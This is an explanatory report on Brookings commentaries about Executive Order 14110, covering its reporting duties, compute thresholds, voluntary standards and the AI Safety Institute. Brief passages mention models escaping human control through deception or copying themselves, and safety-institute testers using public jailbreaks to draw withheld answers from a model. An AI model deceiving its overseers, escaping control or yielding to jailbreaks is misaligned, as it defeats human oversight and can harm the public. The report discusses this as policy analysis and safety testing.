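# Brookings analyses of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110, October to December 2023

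## What did the order do, and what did Brookings authors publish about it?

Executive Order 14110 set out which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) United States government agencies should study, what they should ask of companies and how they should use the technology themselves. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In the weeks after the signing, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published commentaries on the order. Nearly all the authors welcomed at least part of it. They differed over how much it could achieve, and a few thought that one part of it would do harm.

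### What an executive order can do

Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes executive orders as written instruments through which a president issues directives to shape policy. The Constitution does not mention them and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but that power counts as an inherent part of the presidency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014), an order's requirements may have the force of law only where the president acts on a power that the Constitution confers or Congress has delegated. Congress also controls federal spending. Section 13 of Biden's order accordingly made all of it subject to existing law and available funds. The section added that the order created no right enforceable in court, so someone whom a federal agency's algorithm had treated unfairly could not sue under it.

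Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) pointed out in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability* that an executive order cannot create a new regulator or grant new regulatory powers over companies. Biden's lawyers therefore had to work from existing laws. They used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industry and national defence, to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. For most other businesses, the order relied on guidance, agencies' existing powers and the government's purchasing power.

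Even within the government, the order's reach was uneven. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, defines "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies, which work outside the president's direct command. The order therefore gave the Department of Commerce tasks and deadlines but only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, to consider using its existing powers.

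A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example: George W. Bush revoked one of President Clinton's orders in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's replacement in January 2009. According to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders*, Congress can pass a law to override an order that rests on power it delegated, but not one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. Congress can also write an order's text into a statute, which would have protected Order 14110 from the next president.

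### Eight priorities and more than 100 tasks

Biden's order named eight principles and gave each a section of its own. They were:

- safety and security
- innovation and competition
- support for workers
- equity and civil rights
- protection of consumers
- privacy
- the government's own use of AI
- American leadership abroad

A new White House AI Council, made up mostly of cabinet secretaries and senior presidential aides, was to coordinate the work.

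The order directed over 50 federal entities to carry out more than 100 specific actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Safety and security accounted for 27 requirements and involved more than 30 of the entities, while innovation and competition accounted for 21 requirements. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, or about 110 pages in the version most commentators read.

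Most of the order's deadlines fell within a year. A board that funds government technology had 30 days to consider giving AI projects priority. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, had 540 days, until April 2025, to set up at least four new AI research institutes. Trump revoked the order three months before that deadline. Guidance on how agencies should label their own digital content was due in June 2025, according to Harris and Jaikaran.

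Little in the order was wholly new. Turner Lee (2024), in *How the White House Executive Order on AI ensures an effective governance*, traced it to three forerunners:

- **The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.** The White House science office published this non-binding document in October 2022. It set out five principles, among them protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative.
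- **The AI Risk Management Framework.** This voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems followed in January 2023. It came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies.
- **The companies' voluntary commitments.** In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs) and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September.

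The order directed agencies to build on the Blueprint and the Framework. It also turned part of what the companies had promised into a reporting requirement for the largest models, under which they had to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025), Executive Order 14179 required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. The review was needed because rules and guidance that an agency has issued do not lapse when the order behind them is revoked.

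### The publications and their authors

The first Brookings reaction came on the day of the signing, when Nicol Turner Lee, who directs its Center for Technology Innovation, spoke in Bennett, Cuevas and Jacobson's PBS NewsHour segment *Biden signs order establishing standards to manage artificial intelligence risks*. She was more worried about AI systems already in use than about the future ones that the order's testing rules would cover. Asked how the government would enforce standards for watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it), she called the order "a nonbinding agreement" and said that it was "not regulation". That was a fair description of the watermarking provisions but went too far for the order as a whole, since agencies had to obey it and the largest developers had to report.

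Later that week, Brookings published *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a round-up of 14 short expert comments. Turner Lee wrote on civil rights. Cameron Kerry, a privacy specialist who had served in the Obama administration, called the order a "full mobilization of the federal government around AI". Mark MacCarthy and Tom Wheeler emphasized the order's limited power to compel action, while Darrell West focused on how little it did about disinformation in the coming election. Aaron Klein noted that financial regulators were largely missing from the order. Chinasa Okolo wanted the general public involved in the process, and Rashawn Ray wanted AI tools to pass a test of statistical significance before being used in policing, courts, health care or hiring.

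Several contributors worked mainly outside Brookings. Brookings lists John Villasenor, who objected to the order's reporting requirements, as a nonresident senior fellow and a professor of engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles. Courtney Radsch, who complained that the order did not address the power of the big technology companies, directed a centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, according to the institute's notice of the round-up.

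Brookings' *Toward international cooperation on AI governance*, an article on the order's effects abroad, describes the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at the start of November as still to come. It argues that American rules would spread because the federal government buys so much that suppliers would converge on its standards, and because other governments were already borrowing from Washington. The G7 group of rich democracies had just issued a code of conduct for AI developers based on the July commitments. In the round-up, Andrew Wyckoff emphasised Japan's role in the same code. Japan had put AI on the G7's agenda in 2016, proposing eight guidelines that led to the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, and it held the G7 presidency when the code came out. The two accounts are compatible, but Wyckoff's gives reason to doubt that other countries were waiting for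 the United States to lead. Wyckoff also thought the harder task would be getting governments to carry out principles that 50 countries had already signed.

Turner Lee discussed the order again on 3 November in a Brookings podcast, *Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence* (2023). This time the discussion covered the Defense Production Act and included a warning that a new president would weaken the order "if Congress doesn't act". Turner Lee expected the order to nudge Congress, with "the little wins" passing before the harder ones, and described its text as a source of language for future bills.

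In the longest of these pieces, published on 16 November, Friedler, Haven and Chen read the order together with the draft OMB memo, the White House budget office's guidance on how agencies should use AI. Janet Haven was executive director and Brian Chen policy director of Data & Society, a research institute outside Brookings. *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023), which Brookings published on 22 November, expands on Villasenor's objection in the round-up that a government database of large computing clusters, and of the measures that protect AI models, would itself attract spies and hackers.

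Brookings published other work on AI policy in the same month. *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023) is the transcript of a public conversation on 13 November between Okolo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. *Toward International Cooperation on Foundational AI Models* (Meltzer, 2023), published three days later, discusses the part that trade agreements and international economic policy could play.

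None of this amounts to a Brookings position. The institution attaches a notice to its publications that each represents "the sole views of its author(s)", and the contradictions between them support this. Turner Lee testified to Congress about the order in March 2024, invited by the Democrats, Biden's party, as the minority's witness (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). The published testimony included a disclosure that Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had all signed the July commitments, were general, unrestricted donors to Brookings, and a statement that donations had not influenced its findings. MacCarthy recommended a proposal by Alex Engler, a former Brookings scholar who had by then joined the White House science office. The texts show no sign that the donors got gentler treatment. Radsch accused a handful of big technology firms of releasing products that their own staff had called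 unsafe, and MacCarthy wanted more legal duties for AI companies.

### Where the authors agreed and where they split

The most common view was that the order was a large step but that only Congress could complete the work. Wheeler argued this most fully, writing that the president had gone as far as existing authority allowed, that most of what remained was guidance, and that a successor could undo it all "with the stroke of a pen". Friedler and colleagues gave the same warning. Of the 14 contributors to the Brookings round-up, five (Turner Lee, Joseph Keller, MacCarthy, West and Wheeler) said outright that Congress had to act, and Okolo treated the order as a step towards legislation. The rest mostly wrote about what the order included or left out.

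Brookings authors disagreed most sharply about the reports that developers of large models had to file. Wheeler considered this use of the Defense Production Act the order's most consequential feature, Villasenor called it a "problematic expansion" of the law, and Friedler and colleagues found the testing behind the reports too narrow. Views also differed on how much the order required. MacCarthy saw "slim pickings" outside national security, while Friedler and colleagues saw "hard accountability", largely because they gave more weight to the rules for the government's own AI. Friedler and colleagues were also more confident about civil rights, where they thought enforcement agencies could do a good deal with existing law, while Turner Lee asked how anyone would recognise a violation inside a system nobody can see into.

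### The environment, the regions and the future of work

Joseph Keller's comment, on AI's environmental effects, was one of three in the round-up on subjects that the other authors covered briefly or not at all. Training a large model consumes a great deal of energy and other natural resources, and companies do not always collect or publish the figures. Keller wanted the industry to pledge more openness and the United States to become a leader in requiring such reports, since the European Union and Britain had already begun to strengthen their reporting. The order asked the Department of Energy how AI could improve the electricity grid and help reduce climate risks, but it did not make companies report their energy and water use. Friedler and colleagues also noticed this gap and called it a missed opportunity. Neither piece names a statute that would have let a president require such reports,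 and without one the demand belongs with Congress. Federal policy has since moved away from Keller's concern. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to reduce federal barriers to building data centres.

Mark Muro, of the institution's metropolitan policy programme, welcomed the parts of the order that might spread AI research and jobs beyond the few places where they were clustering. Muro particularly welcomed a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers far from the big technology hubs access to computing power and data. Muro also praised the NSF's network of AI research institutes, which reached nearly 40 states, but believed that the order did not name it, although Section 5.2 called for at least four institutes on top of the 25 that the NSF already funded. Villasenor quoted that provision in the same round-up. The section also told the NSF to launch at least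 one Regional Innovation Engine, a regional research and development programme, with a focus on AI.

Anton Korinek, an economist who had co-written a paper calling for regulation of the most advanced AI, was the most relieved of the contributors about safety ("I will sleep a little better tonight") and among the most uneasy about jobs. Korinek wrote that nobody knew how fast AI would advance, and that governments should think very seriously about the possibility that it could "perform virtually all white-collar work relatively soon". The order's response to job losses was modest by comparison. It asked the president's economic advisers for a report on AI and the labour market, and the Department of Labor for another on how agencies could support displaced workers. Friedler and colleagues were content with this broad approach. They thought the evidence on automation was more mixed, and gave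 more space to software that already helps to hire and manage people. Korinek asked for "additional steps" but didn't specify them. The order's stated policy was to adapt job training as AI "creates new jobs and industries", which assumes that displaced office workers will have other work to retrain for. In the case that worried Korinek, much of that work would have gone too.

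## Were the reporting duties for large AI models well designed?

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that put duties on private AI developers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that they intended to. The definition in the Federal Register covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its public version had safeguards.

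Developers had to tell the federal government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- how the model performed in red-teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail or cause harm), and what the company had done to make it safer

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Companies kept their models' weights, and the section gave the government no power to stop a model's training or release.

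The order required Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. The order set interim thresholds until Commerce issued its first definition. A model was reportable if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster was reportable if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

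The main figures are consistent with each other. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 per cent of full speed it would take 29 days. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, estimates that the cluster would need around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about 318 times less computation than the threshold. The firm also cited an official's remark, reported in *Time*, that the White House had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably include the next generation.

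Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That provision relied on a separate emergency-powers law. The argument at Brookings was about the domestic reports.

### A production law used to collect information

In the Brookings round-up, Villasenor objected first to the legal basis for the reporting duties. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to help the government obtain goods for national security. Villasenor thought presidents had been stretching it for decades, and that using it to set up a "comprehensive new regulatory framework" for AI developers continued the trend. Wheeler valued the use of the Act because it let the president compel companies to report. These views are compatible, since using the Act could be important even if the legal authority for doing so was doubtful.

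How doubtful the legal basis for the reporting duties was depends on which part of the Defense Production Act one reads. The Act's best-known powers, in Title I, let the government put its orders ahead of other customers' or make a company accept a contract. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden used Title VII, which deals with gathering information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's proposal for a permanent reporting rule, quotes the provision, which lets the president require reports from "any person" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau reasoned that arms makers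 would build AI models into aircraft, signals equipment and cyber defences, so the government needed to know who was making the models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

Republicans had attacked the legal basis six months earlier, at a hearing on 21 March 2024 recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, argued that the United States had no shortage of AI for the Act to remedy and that the section would produce only documents. He added that Congress was already considering 28 AI bills and that the president could not use the Act to move before Congress did. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter to Commerce from 20 state attorneys general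 that made much the same argument.

Turner Lee was the only one of the four witnesses to defend the order. She described it as preparation and said the White House had turned to the Act because Congress had not legislated. That explains why the administration wanted the power but doesn't establish that the administration had it. When a Republican member asked whether executives could go to prison for failing to report, Turner Lee agreed that the enforcement strategy needed clarifying.

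Chilson's points about production would be strong against the Act's Title I powers, but they are weaker against the reporting power, which covers studies of an industry's capabilities and doesn't depend on a shortage. The harder question for the government was whether regular safety reports from a handful of companies, with no end date, still amounted to studying the industrial base. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) put the Act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI, while the law firm Morrison Foerster left the question open. Because Trump revoked the order, courts no longer had a reason to settle it.

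Villasenor's unease about stretching the Act looks more justified now than it did in 2023. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, and using it that way would be far more coercive than anything Biden had done. But Biden's order had made it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all.

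### The reports as a target list

Villasenor's other objection, developed in the Brookings article of 22 November 2023, was about security. A jewellery shop is safer when thieves have to guess at its defences. By the same reasoning, a government file on how each company guards its model weights would help a foreign state steal them, and a register of large clusters would help an enemy choose targets for a cyberattack on American computing.

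The article gives two examples of governments failing to protect sensitive data. In the mid-2010s, a foreign state reportedly broke into the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, and took information on tens of millions of people. On 9 November 2023, Maine announced that a cyberattack on a state computer system had exposed the data of about 1.3 million people. The state's population is just under 1.4 million. Tax authorities need sensitive records to do their work, but according to the article, there is no similar need for a database of private computing assets.

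Mace took up the "target list" argument at the March hearing and added that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. Turner Lee said Commerce could keep the reports out of China's hands, but Chilson said it could not.

In its proposed rule, the bureau promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Act, which forbids officials to publish them unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. This protects against disclosure but does little to prevent theft. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to store it. It also proposed that companies email their quarterly notifications, which would list the large training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months.

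The article recommended writing the rules on the assumption that foreign states would obtain whatever companies reported, and so collecting only highly generalised information. This seems sensible for computing clusters, since officials could learn a site's approximate size and region without holding its exact address, and large data centres are hard to hide anyway. It would work badly for the protection of model weights, because officials need to know whether a company's defences would stop a capable attacker, and they can't determine that from a vague answer. The Act also allows officials to inspect premises and records, so Commerce could have examined the most sensitive arrangements at the company's own site without keeping a detailed copy.

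### Which models the threshold caught

Friedler and colleagues found the section too narrow. Because it relied on the Defense Production Act, the reports covered dangers to national defence and critical infrastructure, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, but left out most other concerns about generative AI. This criticism is in tension with Villasenor's, because a duty to report on, say, discrimination would have been much harder to justify under a law about defence production.

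They also wrote that the definitions of the covered systems appeared to have been "copied wholesale" from a policy document by OpenAI and others, and that the size thresholds had little justification. They did not give the document's title in their text, but it may well have been *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that Korinek had written with OpenAI staff and others. If this inference is right, the same proposal reassured Korinek and made Friedler and colleagues suspicious.

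The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26 operations, and choosing it to exclude existing models is a matter of convenience. The argument for using computation at all is better, because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends such a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer examination, and advises regulators to update it and add other measures. Section 4.2 used the figure in roughly this way, to trigger a report, and let Commerce revise it.

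Friedler and colleagues predicted that technical change could make the thresholds miss the most harmful systems, and by 2026 there was good evidence for this. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a December post on X by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. Even so, a threshold meant to catch the generation after GPT-4 would have missed many of the leading models three years later.

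Lowering the threshold would have created another problem. Projections by the research group Epoch AI indicate that any fixed threshold will cover a large number of models as computing gets cheaper, unless regulators raise it over time. The same threshold can therefore miss an efficient model with dangerous abilities while still covering ordinary ones. Revising it regularly helps only if regulators also have some way to measure what the models can do. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model focused on dangerous abilities, but its interim reporting test was based almost entirely on computation.

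### Six training runs

The 22 November article also raised the question of how to count the operations. If a company makes five test runs before a final one, does it add up all six? If each run took 2 × 10^25 operations, the six together would total 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, although each run alone would reach only a fifth of it.

The order applied to "any model that was trained using" more than the stated amount of computing power. This most naturally means that runs whose results the company threw away did not count towards the final model's total, though the wording also allows the reading that they did. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a clearer test, under which companies would have to report any single training run of more than 10^26 operations. None of the six runs in the example would meet that test.

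The bureau's definition of training included later fine-tuning but did not specify whether a company should add the fine-tuning to the original run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why this omission matters more now. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the computation. Developers have since come to rely on other methods, such as generating artificial training data or training one model on the outputs of another, and counting only the model's own training can leave out much of that work.

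Developers can estimate the number of operations without monitoring the chip, so the article's further concern, that modern chips make individual operations very hard to count, was less serious. For a standard language model, they can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and then by six. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23, almost exactly the 3.14 × 10^23 that Morrison Foerster cites. The bureau settled one remaining ambiguity by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. An error of a few per cent would matter only to a company very close to the reporting threshold.

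Some companies might have kept their models just below the reporting threshold. Morrison Foerster expected this, noting that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under an American export limit. Chilson told the House hearing that developers might limit the size of their models to avoid reporting.

### Did companies have to test their models?

Friedler and colleagues slightly overstated the order when they wrote that it required companies to perform red-teaming in line with guidance from NIST. Until NIST had written that guidance, developers were to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects, so a company that had done no such tests would have had no results to send. The subjects were biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

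Once NIST had issued its guidance, the order required developers to report a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on that guidance. Section 4.2 did not tell developers to run such tests, and the order instructed NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" them to do so. Friedler and colleagues probably read the reporting duty as assuming that tests would take place, which is a possible reading. Wheeler's description, that companies had to share the results of safety tests, was closer to the text.

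This strengthens their wider criticism that the order relied on red-teaming alone for generative AI. They thought red-teaming worked best alongside other checks, such as impact assessments and public consultation. Developers did also have to describe their security and other safety measures, but all of this information came from the companies themselves, and the section did not provide for government testers to try the models.

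### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Chilson said at the March hearing that he had heard some companies had received requests as early as mid-December. This was puzzling because no existing model was thought to meet the threshold. The likely explanation is that the order also covered companies that only intended to build such a model.

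On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have made this survey quarterly. After each notification, the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau kept the threshold of 10^26 for models but raised the networking speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

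The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or about two months of one person's work. That is little for a company that can afford such a cluster, which weakens the 22 November article's warning that onerous reporting could drive AI development abroad. An American company also could not have avoided the rule by training at a foreign branch, because the rule covered foreign branches. Companies had a stronger reason to object to the sensitivity of the information they had to reveal.

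The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. Its rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order three months later, and the bureau appears not to have issued a final version.

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the government can neither approve nor block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

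The newer order is weaker than Section 4.2 because companies can refuse. For companies that agree, it goes further, since officials can examine the model themselves and don't have to rely on the developer's account of its own tests. Making that access compulsory would bring back the legal argument of 2023. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considers three statutes that a president might use to require such vetting and quickly dismisses all but the Defense Production Act.

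## Did the order rely too much on voluntary standards?

Apart from the duty to report on large models, most of what the order offered AI companies was advice, and NIST had to write much of it. Section 4.1, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the agency 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce:

- a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video)
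- a companion to its guide to secure software development, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models
- guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models
- the beginnings of a programme of guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity

NIST is not a regulator, so its guidance binds a company only when something else, such as a statute, a regulator's rule or a contract, requires the company to follow it. For example, Section 4.4 of the order directed the White House science office to write a framework encouraging makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. The makers were free to ignore it, but agencies that fund life-science research then had to require the researchers they funded to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier that ignored it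 therefore stood to lose those customers. Critics at Brookings thought the order had too few requirements of this kind.

### A choice or a legal limit?

In the Brookings round-up, MacCarthy complained that, outside national security, the order told "agency after agency" to develop voluntary standards, principles and best practices, as if these were enough. MacCarthy preferred to leave AI risks to the agencies that already knew each field, rather than create a new AI regulator, because a model's risks appear when somebody uses it for a particular purpose. But MacCarthy thought those agencies needed new powers, which the order did not stretch existing law to provide. The administration also had not said what it wanted from Congress, apart from a privacy law to protect children.

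The order required even less than MacCarthy's examples suggest. MacCarthy wrote that it tasked the Federal Trade Commission with promoting competition and mandated a system for checking medical AI before and after it goes on sale. But section 5.3 only encouraged the commission to consider acting, and section 8(b) directed the Department of Health and Human Services to develop a strategy and a policy on such checks.

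The complaint about Congress is less fair, because the order called for several reports that could recommend new laws or rules, on subjects including AI and biological weapons, AI in criminal justice, support for displaced workers, and models whose weights anyone can download. The health department also had to identify where it might need new statutory authority over AI in drug development. The administration had only postponed the question, but the deadlines for these reports ran from April to October 2024, which left Congress little time before the November election.

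Wheeler explained the order's soft language differently, writing that the president's mandatory authority "runs dry" beyond the reporting duty, the rules for the government's own AI and the call to enforce existing laws. Given the limits on executive orders, this accounts for most of the text better than MacCarthy's view does.

Neither author mentioned section 4.3, which did try to turn voluntary guidance into rules. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. Within another 240 days, agencies with authority over those industries were to take steps to mandate some or all of the guidelines "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Biden could ask for this because Congress had already given the agencies power over their industries. The weakness was the timetable, since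 federal regulations usually take longer than that to draft, put out for comment and finish. If Homeland Security took all 180 days, until 27 April 2024, the agencies' deadline would have been 23 December, four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

### Disinformation and the 2024 election

West expected a "tsunami of disinformation" in the 2024 elections and thought the order would do little to stem it. The order's labelling rules covered only the government's own material, and extending them to anyone else's content would require new legislation. West wanted Congress to make campaigns disclose their use of AI-generated content.

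Section 4.5 of the order relied mostly on voluntary guidance. It first called for a Commerce Department report on ways to label synthetic content, trace its origin and detect it, and then for guidance on the available tools. Only the last step was binding, when the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish. Such labels help voters confirm that a government video is real, but they do much less to expose a fake, because the forger can leave the label off.

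The order's deadlines strengthen West's criticism. The report was due in June 2024, the guidance 180 days later, in December, and the labelling instructions 180 days after that. Only the report was due before Americans voted on 5 November 2024.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined known uses of AI in elections around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their list misses any uses that nobody noticed, but it gives little support to West's forecast of a "tsunami".

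### Banks and big technology firms

Klein objected that the order largely overlooked financial regulators. It required the Treasury to write one report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, and merely encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to use their powers. Klein found this surprising so soon after bank supervisors had missed obvious problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023.

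Section 8(a) of the order covered the banking regulators, although the order did not name them. The section encouraged all independent regulatory agencies to consider making rules on AI, and listed "risks to financial stability" among the dangers. It also suggested that they clarify how carefully the companies they regulate must check the AI services they buy. Section 7.3(b) encouraged the housing and consumer-finance agencies to consider requiring companies to test their lending models for bias. Biden went no further than encouragement because section 3(a) exempted independent regulators. Klein acknowledged a year later that this was "a common practice for executive orders".

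Klein also worried that regulators would hold new AI lending tools to strict standards while exempting FICO, the dominant American credit score, which critics say perpetuates racial bias. The order did not require that exemption and left the decision to regulators. It defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which is broad enough to include a credit score, and section 7.3(b) referred to underwriting models in general.

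By the order's first anniversary, Klein was calling the Treasury's response "the gold standard" in a follow-up Brookings collection (2024). The Treasury had written its report, and the council through which it works with other financial regulators had held a two-day symposium on AI, where Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen announced a request for information on how financial firms use AI and what could go wrong. Brookings co-hosted the symposium, so Klein had a connection to the work he was praising. None of this work required banks to do anything, so MacCarthy's criticism still applied to finance.

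Radsch was wrong to write that the order did not address the advantages the largest technology firms had built up in data, computing power, chips and cloud services. Section 2(b) described dominant firms' use of these assets against competitors as a risk, and section 5.3(a) told agencies to use their authorities to address "concentrated control of key inputs". Radsch was closer to the truth about the order's effect, since some of its more specific instructions on competition were very small in scale. One gave priority to up to $2 million in prize money for start-up programmes that added AI training or other AI resources.

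In the anniversary collection, Radsch put the AI market's revenues over the year at more than $214 billion and concluded that the order had done little about monopoly power. Radsch now wanted the government to regulate cloud providers as public utilities, which would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

### How optional standards gain force

Other Brookings authors expected voluntary standards to matter more than MacCarthy did. The article on international cooperation cited federal purchasing as one reason, and also expected many of the standards to be taken up by the ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards. Kerry thought common standards could bridge differences between countries' laws. Wyckoff noted that the G7's code of conduct mirrored much of the order, and proposed that OECD countries review their own AI principles together in 2024.

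Government purchasing is the most convincing of these routes, because a company that wants the contract has to accept its terms. In 2024 Kerry suggested that the OMB memo might be the order's most consequential product, with its rules for agencies' own AI reaching the market through their purchases. But purchasing has little influence on companies that sell nothing to the government, and a later president can change the terms. The order also did not commit to using purchasing for labels, since Section 4.5(d) required the council that writes federal purchasing rules only to "consider" an amendment.

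The G7 route was weaker because the code was itself voluntary, and companies that had signed the July 2023 commitments had already made much the same promises.

### The AI Safety Institute

NIST published its two companion documents in July 2024, on time. Its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models took longer. A second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. (The introduction to Brookings' anniversary collection also credits the order with the AI Risk Management Framework, but NIST had published that nine months before Biden signed.)

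On 1 November 2023 the Commerce Department also announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In November 2024 it reported that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than the previous version in biology, cybersecurity and software development. Its researchers had also used publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) to get answers that the model should have withheld. The institute also tested OpenAI's o1 model, but published the results 13 days after the full version came out.

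These agreements gave government experts direct access that the compulsory reports did not, but only with the companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

MacCarthy argued in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (March 2025) that Congress should make the institute permanent and fund it properly, but leave testing voluntary. Since 2017, NIST had similarly tested facial recognition algorithms that developers chose to submit. It ranked them by how accurately they identified people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so that buyers could compare them.

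A critic of voluntary measures can consistently support publishing test results. They do more than a guide to best practice because they give customers a reason to avoid a careless company. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its data, but has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. The market incentive is therefore weakest for biological weapons, which MacCarthy considered one of the real risks.

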